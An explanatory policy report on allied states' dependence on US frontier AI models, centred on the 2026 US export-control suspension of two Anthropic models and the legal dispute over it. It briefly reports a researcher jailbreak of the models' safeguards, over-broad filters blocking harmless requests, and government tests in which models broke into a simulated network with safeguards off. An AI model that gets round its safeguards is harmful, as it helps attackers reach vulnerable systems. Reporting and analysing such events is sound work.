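# Can allied states count on continued access to frontier AI models in a crisis?

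## What does a state depend on when it uses another country's frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to answer requests is called inference. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so that anyone can download and run them, and these are called open-weight models. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

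Very few countries are home to such companies, and nearly all the others are customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, in which the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and account for all fifty of the top-ranked models. Europe was already a heavy customer of foreign technology. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing.

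A supplier state is the state whose law governs the company that provides a model. A buyer state is one whose government, firms or public services use a model from abroad, and an ally is a buyer state that has a defence treaty or a standing security partnership with the supplier. Allies worry that in a crisis they will face a cutoff (a complete stop in access, whoever orders it) or throttling (reduced or slower service). That worry became concrete with the June 2026 suspension, when the developer Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days after a US export control order. An export control is a legal rule that forbids supplying a good, software or technology to foreigners without a government licence.

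Europeans often conflate the risk of losing access to a US service with the risk of US access to their data. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) distinguishes the US power to shut off a service from its power to make a provider hand over stored data. Good encryption helps against a demand for data but can't restore a service that has been shut off.

### One request, from the call centre and back

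An emergency call centre in an allied European country might use an application that transcribes calls, translates for callers who do not speak the local language, and suggests how urgent each case is. This example is invented but close to reality. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting one of the models that went offline in June 2026.

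The request starts in the application, which turns speech into text, adds instructions and sends both on. The agency, the firm that wrote the application and the buyer state's own regulator can each stop the service at this point. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would sort services into four assurance levels and require public agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work, which in some cases would mean replacing a foreign service with a European one. An agency could therefore lose its model because of a rule its own side wrote to protect it, though presumably with more warning than a foreign order would give.

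The state also depends on the model's host. The application sends its package to an API, an interface through which one program makes requests of another. The developer may run that interface itself or let a cloud company offer the model. OpenAI, for instance, announced GPT-6 Astra for its own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock. When a cloud company offers the model, it holds the customer's account and can suspend it. In a similar case involving email, reports said that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft-hosted mailbox after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected that testimony, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. Chavez does not claim to know exactly what happened,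 but argues that one sanction was enough to put the court's email at risk because the provider was American.

The request then reaches a data centre, where chips hold the weights and compute the answer. Whoever runs the building can slow the service by switching chips to another customer, which can happen almost immediately. The developer decides which versions of the model exist, who may use them and at what price. Both can do this without a government's instruction. SpaceX, which controlled the Starlink satellite service and set its terms, limited Ukraine's use of it without any US order. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht similarly complains that buyers of ordinary API access to AI usually cannot enforce the conditions, and that the sellers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and range of models.

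Before an answer reaches the user, it has to pass the developer's safeguards, which are meant to keep the model from helping with dangerous requests. These can also block harmless requests, even outside a crisis. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users complained the model's safeguards were too broad. For a dispatcher handling a poisoning, an over-cautious filter could have the same effect as a brief outage.

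The supplier state's law binds the developer, and also the host if the host is American. Sanctions can bar firms from dealing with a named person or body, and export controls can block supply by destination, use or the user's nationality. A state cannot get around an order to the developer by changing hosts. In June 2026, businesses that reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the developer, not the platforms.

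All of these failures look the same to the dispatcher, who sees no suggestion. She then needs a fallback, either a second model or a manual procedure. Knowing the path by which the model reaches her helps show whether a fallback would work. A second application on another cloud that calls the same model gives no protection against an order to the developer. A second American model may be little better if the order covers several developers. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent systems at once.

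### Why a data centre on home soil is not enough

The obvious response is to host the machines at home, and US cloud companies now market "sovereign cloud" services to states that want this. Rudolph (2025), in *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech. Here’s How*, traces the term back to at least 2016, when it referred to French efforts to shield cloud infrastructure from US law enforcement's requests for data. The idea therefore developed in response to concerns about access to data, which may be part of why it is poorly suited to preventing a cutoff.

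A call centre that uses a foreign model hosted ten kilometres away still depends on weights licensed from the developer, and on updates, chips and support. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish data localisation, which requires only that data stay in the country, from data sovereignty, which means control over the data and the technology that stores and processes it. A state can meet the localisation requirement and still depend on foreign cloud services, foreign APIs and models that others trained. They add that a state can lose control later, as updates and links to outside services bring foreign dependencies into a system that began as national.

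In the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about seventy per cent of national AI projects involve at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. According to the index, national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

Sovereign clouds offer some protection. Amazon has EU residents operate its European Sovereign Cloud. Microsoft has committed to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop service, and Google offers a version that can run with no outside connection. Chavez judges that none of this can stop a cutoff, since a sanctions order overrides any contract, but that it can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it. A delay helps an emergency service a lot, provided there is a fallback to move to. According to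 the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), even the strictest European rules on ownership, certification and EU staffing would not have preserved access in June 2026, because access depended on control over the model.

The exception is a state that has the weights on machines it controls, either under a special licence or because the model is open-weight. Nobody abroad can stop its inference by closing an account, but the supplier can still end updates and support.

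### Four ways to lose access

Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, sorts the importer's risk into three levels. At the mildest, the exporter behaves like a predatory software company, raising prices and, a year later, no longer giving the buyer the full-powered version. Competition among vendors solves this as long as the buyer has not locked itself into one of them.

At the next level, the exporter restricts supply, as the oil cartel OPEC does. A software licence costs its seller almost nothing to keep honouring, but every answer from a model uses computing power that its owner could use for something else. Infrastructure companies might hold capacity back to keep prices up, and exporters might move it to large training runs or to customers at home. The buyer cannot build a reserve against this, as it can with gas, because answers to questions that have not yet been asked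 cannot be stored. The exporter can also always cite a constraint that the contract does not cover. Computing power under the buyer state's own control helps here, at a cost.

The worst level is an outright cutoff, with the exporter in the role of Russia. Leicht calls this a nuclear option because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time, but he does not think an importer can rule it out. In his view, a country that ran its whole economy on AI built at home for wartime would be broke by the time the war came. He distinguishes between the levels because governments choose the wrong protection. A second vendor does little against a cutoff, and a price rise does not justify building a national model.

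Events in 2026 call for a fourth form of loss, tiered access, in which some users get the strongest models earlier than others, or exclusively. Leicht comes close to this when he mentions a buyer who no longer gets the full-powered version, but he is describing a vendor's decision, and the buyer can switch to another vendor. Switching doesn't help when a government sets the tiers for every vendor. By July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington was also deciding which NATO allies could use models with strong hacking abilities. Some American companies received Anthropic's Mythos model on 26 June, according to *US releases powerful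 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the EU agency was testing it only in September, after negotiations.

The Biden administration had already issued a rule in January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers. It put eighteen close allies in the top tier and capped the computing power that a middle tier, which included other allies, could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Tiering is the least noticeable of the four losses, because no contract is broken and the call centre's model keeps working as before.

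An older model is probably good enough for transcribing emergency calls, but cyber defence is different. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A defender with only the older model may miss holes that an attacker with the newer one would find.

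This argument has limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the models' safeguards off, which is not how the public gets them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers use cheap open models and exploit weaknesses that are not new. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding what to patch first, does not need a frontier model. They still call a model behind the frontier "a floor, not parity", which seems right given the AISI result.

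### Four kinds of crisis

Whether an ally's size or friendship helps it keep access depends on the supplier state's reason for restricting access, and "crisis" covers at least four different reasons.

In a shared emergency, both states face the same enemy, either in a war or in a hacking campaign. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to do most of the work of spying on roughly thirty organisations. If a similar but larger campaign hit both states, the supplier state would want its ally's defenders to have good tools, and the ally would have the most reason to expect them.

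In a dispute between an ally and the supplier state itself, the supplier can use access as leverage. By August 2025, Rudolph, who once ran the cyber and national security unit in the White House budget office, had a long list of possible causes for such a dispute between the US and Europe: European trade practices and treatment of US technology firms, defence spending, the International Criminal Court, and Greenland. The amount of leverage depends on asymmetric dependence, meaning that one side would lose much less than the other if the trade relationship ended. The call centre would miss its model within a minute, while the developer would hardly notice one lost account, though losing a whole continent's accounts would affect it far more. Rudolph thought a US president could shut Europeans out, at least for a time, but he rated the chance as remote because it would damage a trade and investment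 relationship worth 1.6 trillion euros in 2023.

An ally can lose access because of a security concern about the model, even if the ally has done nothing to cause it. The US government acted in June 2026 because it believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. An analysis IAPP published that month argued that this was a contested safety intervention made through the wrong legal instrument, not an attempt to cut off Europe, and that the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan. If that reading is right, nobody was choosing between customers, and a large, friendly customer had no special claim to access.

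The last kind is a shortage, in which the supplier state puts its own needs first, even without hostility or fear. Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and memory that the investment boom has already caused. If these got bad enough, service to foreigners would be a natural thing to cut. This could happen through throttling, with no public order for an ally to protest.

Real crises mix these four kinds of crisis. In 2025, the United States had been helping Ukraine in its war with Russia when a dispute arose between them and Washington temporarily paused intelligence sharing with Kyiv. A war that both states were fighting would also increase the supplier's own demand for computing power, so an ally could be short of service in the kind of crisis where the supplier state most wants it to cope.

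## What happened to allied users when the United States restricted models in 2026?

In April 2026, two months before the US government restricted a frontier model, Anthropic restricted one itself. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company thought it too dangerous for general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, count twelve launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and about forty more American software companies that joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies. Britain's AISI could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

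Most other allies had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded it after learning that the model had found security flaws in systems European banks and governments use daily, and that no European institution could see the findings. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, a European Commission spokesperson responded that once the Commission's AI Office could enforce EU law, from August, it would secure access if it needed to.

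Singapore's response was calmer. On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. "We do not assume that we will always have early access," he said, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). Officials were relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence and partners who had the model.

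Access widened around the end of May, when the US government approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about fifty more. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body with access. The two sides still had to agree terms. According to a source in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the EU wanted a framework that would guarantee secure access. How far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used its model was also unsettled, according to heise online. Some of the delay therefore came from the European side, for defensible reasons.

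SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined Glasswing in early June. Shortly afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to cut it off over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so at once. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* puts the firm's Chinese revenue at about $1.9 million in 2024 and its staff there at seven people, though its parent, SK Group, has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. A major telecoms operator in a US treaty ally therefore lost access to a frontier model because of a request, before anyone had threatened export controls.

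### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told White House officials during a call about another matter that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The officials sent Jassy to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes to do so.

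The formal letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban therefore covered a hospital in Lyon, a Canadian engineer in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

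### Two accounts of the trigger

Amazon reported that its researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards and made it point out flaws in software. Nobody disputes this, but there is disagreement about how much it mattered.

The government said it feared that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Lutnick named China and Russia in his letter, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person familiar with the matter said the order came partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos (Albergotti 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, and that the growing Glasswing list had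 damaged officials' trust in the company. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

According to Anthropic, the bypass exposed nothing special. On 12 June the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said the flaws in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor, already known and within reach of other public models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported tests in which less capable models, including its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how a flaw could be exploited, and every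 model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

These results come from the party with the most to lose, so they deserve some caution. But nearly 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts supported them in an open letter, which asked for the restrictions to end on the grounds that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The government's side is harder to check. In late July, the technical details were still unclear, and so was whether any third party had validated the claims against the model (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

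The two accounts may not conflict. Anthropic tested whether this bypass gave users anything new, and it has much better evidence on that narrow question. Officials may have cared more that someone might later find a wider one, since Fable 5 has the full hacking ability of Mythos behind its safeguards. How worrying that is depends on how much one trusts Anthropic to find such a bypass first, and officials had little trust in the company that week.

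### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place and no clear next step. Allied politicians could do little but comment. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, and Bruno Retaillau, a candidate to succeed him, described the risk in almost the same terms. On 18 June one of Anthropic's managers told reporters in Seoul that he expected the models back within days.

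US institutions were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of more than 100 of them, including companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model again while the French state could not. Albergotti and Smith reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

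On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day through Anthropic's own services, and a little later through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had added a newly trained filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but admitted that it would also stop more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

Mythos 5 took longer to reach allies. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about its international Glasswing partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the EU had been offered access in early June, lost the offer days later and would now "presumably" regain it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the EU had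 gained access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which already existed by then, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it did have some access to frontier models. The export control accounts for only 18 days of the three-month delay. Negotiations took up much of the rest, and it is unclear how much of the delay was due to Anthropic, the EU or Washington.

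On 7 July, Kenneth Tiong, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked how the government would secure access against further American restrictions and, if it could not, how far behind the frontier the country could tolerate being. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that frontier models were helpful for specific uses such as advanced research.

### Restrictions after June

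The June order was the most drastic restriction of the year. The others reached allies by quieter means.

On 26 June, the same day that Lutnick approved the American list for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the administration had asked for this limited release and approved the partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process the company thought optimal. A June executive order had already set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers offer new frontier models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

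In September the White House asked American developers not to share new models with the UK's AISI before release. AISI had perhaps the best access of any allied institution. It had tested Mythos in the spring and helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Under the request, it could still test models once they were public but could no longer warn ministers in advance. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story the next day. As with SK Telecom, the restriction took only a request to developers. It lasted weeks at most.

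Then, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. No government ordered the pause, and it applies equally to Americans. An allied ministry that had planned around the next model still faces a wait of unknown length, with no one in Washington to lobby about it.

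### A scare, a revocable privilege or a grudge?

Observers have read the June suspension in three main ways, and each implies something different about the next time.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls the shutdown the kneejerk response of an administration whose only available tool against an alleged jailbreak was export controls. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than ordering highly profitable American companies to shut off their services. Much of the record fits this view. A chance remark led to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. The government made no demand of any ally, and American users lost the models too. If the Reuters source is right, officials stopped a product that their colleagues had cleared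 that same week.

Haste and the lack of another compulsory tool don't fully explain what happened. Export controls may have been the only way to compel a company, but officials had other ways to get what they wanted. They had just removed SK Telecom with a request, and they asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily before ordering it to. The National Security Agency's earlier lobbying also suggests that some officials were waiting for an occasion to act. Nor does haste fully explain why allies weren't exempted, since officials could have modeled an exemption on the rescinded tier rule of January 2025. Either nobody had time to write one or nobody thought of it, and allies might find the second possibility little more reassuring than hostility.

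Woodward and Rogoyski care less about why the United States restricted the models than about what the restriction showed. They describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw in days, "without notice, and without regard to alliances". They stress that the government had published no criteria for its decision, that it made no exception for allies at first, and that the precedent would probably spread to other firms and later administrations. They are plainly right that the government can withdraw access. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick, in his letter, kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Woodward and Rogoyski also seem right that the precedent would spread, since the government restricted GPT-5.6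 within two weeks.

The phrase about alliances needs qualifying, because Americans were also cut off for the first fortnight. The better evidence for Woodward and Rogoyski comes from the weeks around the order, when nationality did make a difference. SK Telecom lost its access while American partners kept theirs, the approved list of 26 June was entirely American, and ENISA did not get its model until September.

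Reiners mostly doesn't contradict Woodward and Rogoyski, because he is writing about why Washington used its power to restrict models and they are writing about its having that power at all. The motive matters for predicting how often this will happen again, but a hospital planning for an outage needs a fallback either way. Even Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access, which it has so far declined to do.

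On the third reading, the order was retaliation against one company. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and one official there had called Amodei a liar on social media. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity was a factor, though his argument for a standing review agency does not depend on it. Jassy had also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from every laboratory, and the government then acted against only one laboratory, which also suggests retaliation.

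The evidence that the administration was not trying to punish Anthropic is stronger, though not conclusive. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's biggest investors. A few weeks earlier, the administration had approved the company's list of 111 partners, which it would be unlikely to do for a firm it wanted to punish. Before the end of the month, it also pressed OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. It treated OpenAI more gently, with a request before launch rather than a recall with penalties, but Anthropic's model was already on sale. The controls also ended while the Pentagon dispute was still in the courts. Hostility toward Anthropic probably made officials less patient on the afternoon of 12 June, but it is hard to show that it did more.

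If retaliation was the main cause, allies were bystanders and could protect themselves quite cheaply by keeping a second American vendor. A second vendor would have worked in June, when OpenAI's and Google's models remained available as normal. That protection looks weaker now that the government has also limited a release by OpenAI.

### What commercial weight was worth

The June order treated large and small customers alike. The EU, a very large market for American technology, received no exemption in the letter or in the first relaxation two weeks later.

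Commercial ties seem to have helped allied firms get access. When Anthropic widened Glasswing in early June, the new members included Samsung and SK hynix, which make many of the chips that AI hardware needs and had both invested in Anthropic. But SK hynix belongs to the same group as SK Telecom, and that connection did not protect SK Telecom when the White House objected. This is one case, and an unusual one because of the suspicion about China, but it suggests that a customer's value to the developer counts for little once the supplier state objects. AISI probably got early access because it is good at testing models. That skill is useful both to a developer about to launch a model and to a government nervous about it, but it did not prevent the September request.

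The June restriction was milder than a cutoff could be. Older models stayed available throughout, so users whose software could switch to Opus 4.8 lost some quality but kept a working service. The stop was also short, and it came when Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the affected models into their work and had to stop mid-task, but few organisations can have come to depend deeply on Fable 5 so soon. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that allied hospitals and ministries had used for a year.

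Third, Anthropic could not tell allied users from American ones, so an order aimed at foreigners also took the model away from every American customer. Those customers had far more influence in Washington than allied users did, which gave the government a domestic reason to settle quickly, whatever it thought of its allies. This protection was accidental and may not last, because a developer that learns to verify nationality could obey the same order next time by disconnecting only foreigners. The list of 26 June was already a step in that direction, since it restored service to the American institutions the government cared most about while allied ones waited.

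Some people made the commercial argument against the restrictions at the time. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank as saying, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that export controls always encourage customers to find other suppliers, and that this one would help open models. It is unclear whether these warnings influenced anyone in the administration.

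### What ended the suspension

There are three candidates: pressure from customers, the new safeguards, and the promises that Anthropic made to the government.

The argument that outside pressure led the United States to relax the controls is based on timing. Security experts published their open letter on 14 June, leaders discussed access at the G7 summit that week, and Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on 23 June. The United States first relaxed the controls three days later. But officials had already heard the experts' arguments when the talks stalled on 16 June, and none of them has publicly cited complaints from customers or allies as a reason for lifting the controls.

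The new safeguards are a better-supported explanation for why the United States lifted the restrictions. US officials told Anthropic during the talks that they would end them once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. Anthropic then built its filter, and it reports that researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and thought them extremely strong. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

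However, the new filter belongs to Fable 5, and the government first released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 must have become acceptable on 26 June mainly because of the list of who could use it. A better filter can therefore explain the return of Fable 5 four days later, but not the government's earlier and larger change of mind.

Both of Lutnick's letters include Anthropic's promises. By 30 June the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also offered government testers earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside them and a share of its computing power. Lutnick made the end of the controls conditional on these commitments, reserving the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its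 promises.

Public evidence cannot settle what satisfied the government. The negotiations were private, and Axios and Wingrove and Metz both reported at the end of June that the answer was unclear. The documents point to safeguards and promises, but a commerce secretary is unlikely to write in a letter that he gave in to pressure from investors or foreign governments.

Commercial pressure may well have mattered more to Anthropic than to the government. The company had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of $965 billion, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could turn off at will. Every customer who complained or started looking elsewhere gave Anthropic another reason to settle. If large allied customers influenced the outcome, they most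 likely did so indirectly, by making the company more willing to accept Washington's terms.

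## Who has the legal power to stop the service?

Anthropic obeyed the order of 12 June in under five hours, though lawyers still disagree about whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue it. An ally can therefore lose a service for weeks under an order that a court might later strike down.

### A private letter to one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. BIS normally publishes lists of items or foreign buyers for which exporters need a licence. It can also tell a single company in a private letter, which export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives. According to Rozenshtein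 (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, BIS can send such a letter without the public notice and comment period that a new rule would need.

BIS sent such letters fairly regularly before 2026, mostly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

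Lutnick cited much narrower legal grounds. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and on a provision of the 2018 Act about interim controls on emerging technology. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, even though the restrictions also covered users such as a hospital in Denmark.

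The letter also bypassed the officials most likely to speak up for an ally. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that "is informed" letters need no such sign-off. He also said the June letter had not gone through an interagency review. An allied embassy's contacts at the State Department would therefore have had no formal say in the decision.

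Under the 2018 Act, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, so a company that doubts the legality of a letter has a strong reason to comply before challenging it.

### Is a prompt an export?

When a nurse in Lyon sends a question to a model in Virginia, she gets back text but the weights stay in Virginia, so it is not obvious that this counts as an export.

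The government's theory draws on the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a laboratory in California gives its controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer on its staff, that counts as exporting them to Brazil. The June letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners. When Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, he listed deemed exports among the things that no longer needed a licence (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

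Rozenshtein thinks the strength of the theory depends on what the government claims to control. The government's case is easiest to make for the weights, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them alone would not cut off any allied user. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem.

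The government could also try to control dangerous answers. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A separate Just Security article on model outputs says that frontier models can probably generate information these rules cover. On that theory, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they do. The June letter also named the models but no particular outputs.

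The remaining reading, that access itself is an export, is the only one under which an ordinary allied customer clearly loses the service, and it has the weakest legal basis. In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated the advice in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, says that BIS has historically not counted it as an export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, provided they could not download it. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review calls treating a prompt and its answer as a release "a considerable stretch".

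The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

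The analogy is good, though Anthropic would be awkwardly placed to make it, because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek distil its models. A stronger objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so the risk of it might justify cutting off a few suspicious accounts but is a poor reason to cut off a hospital.

Harvard Law Review seems to have the better argument on the text of the rules. Rozenshtein calls the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he also finds it far from clear that remote use is an export, so the two disagree less than their tone suggests.

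### No court or lawmaker has settled it

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, a new model, and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, the emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

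Legion had a difficult case, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger has to show that the department acted entirely outside its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. No ruling in the case is publicly known. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts usually dismiss a case once there is no order left to undo. An emergency control that lasts 18 days can easily end before a judge decides whether it is legal.

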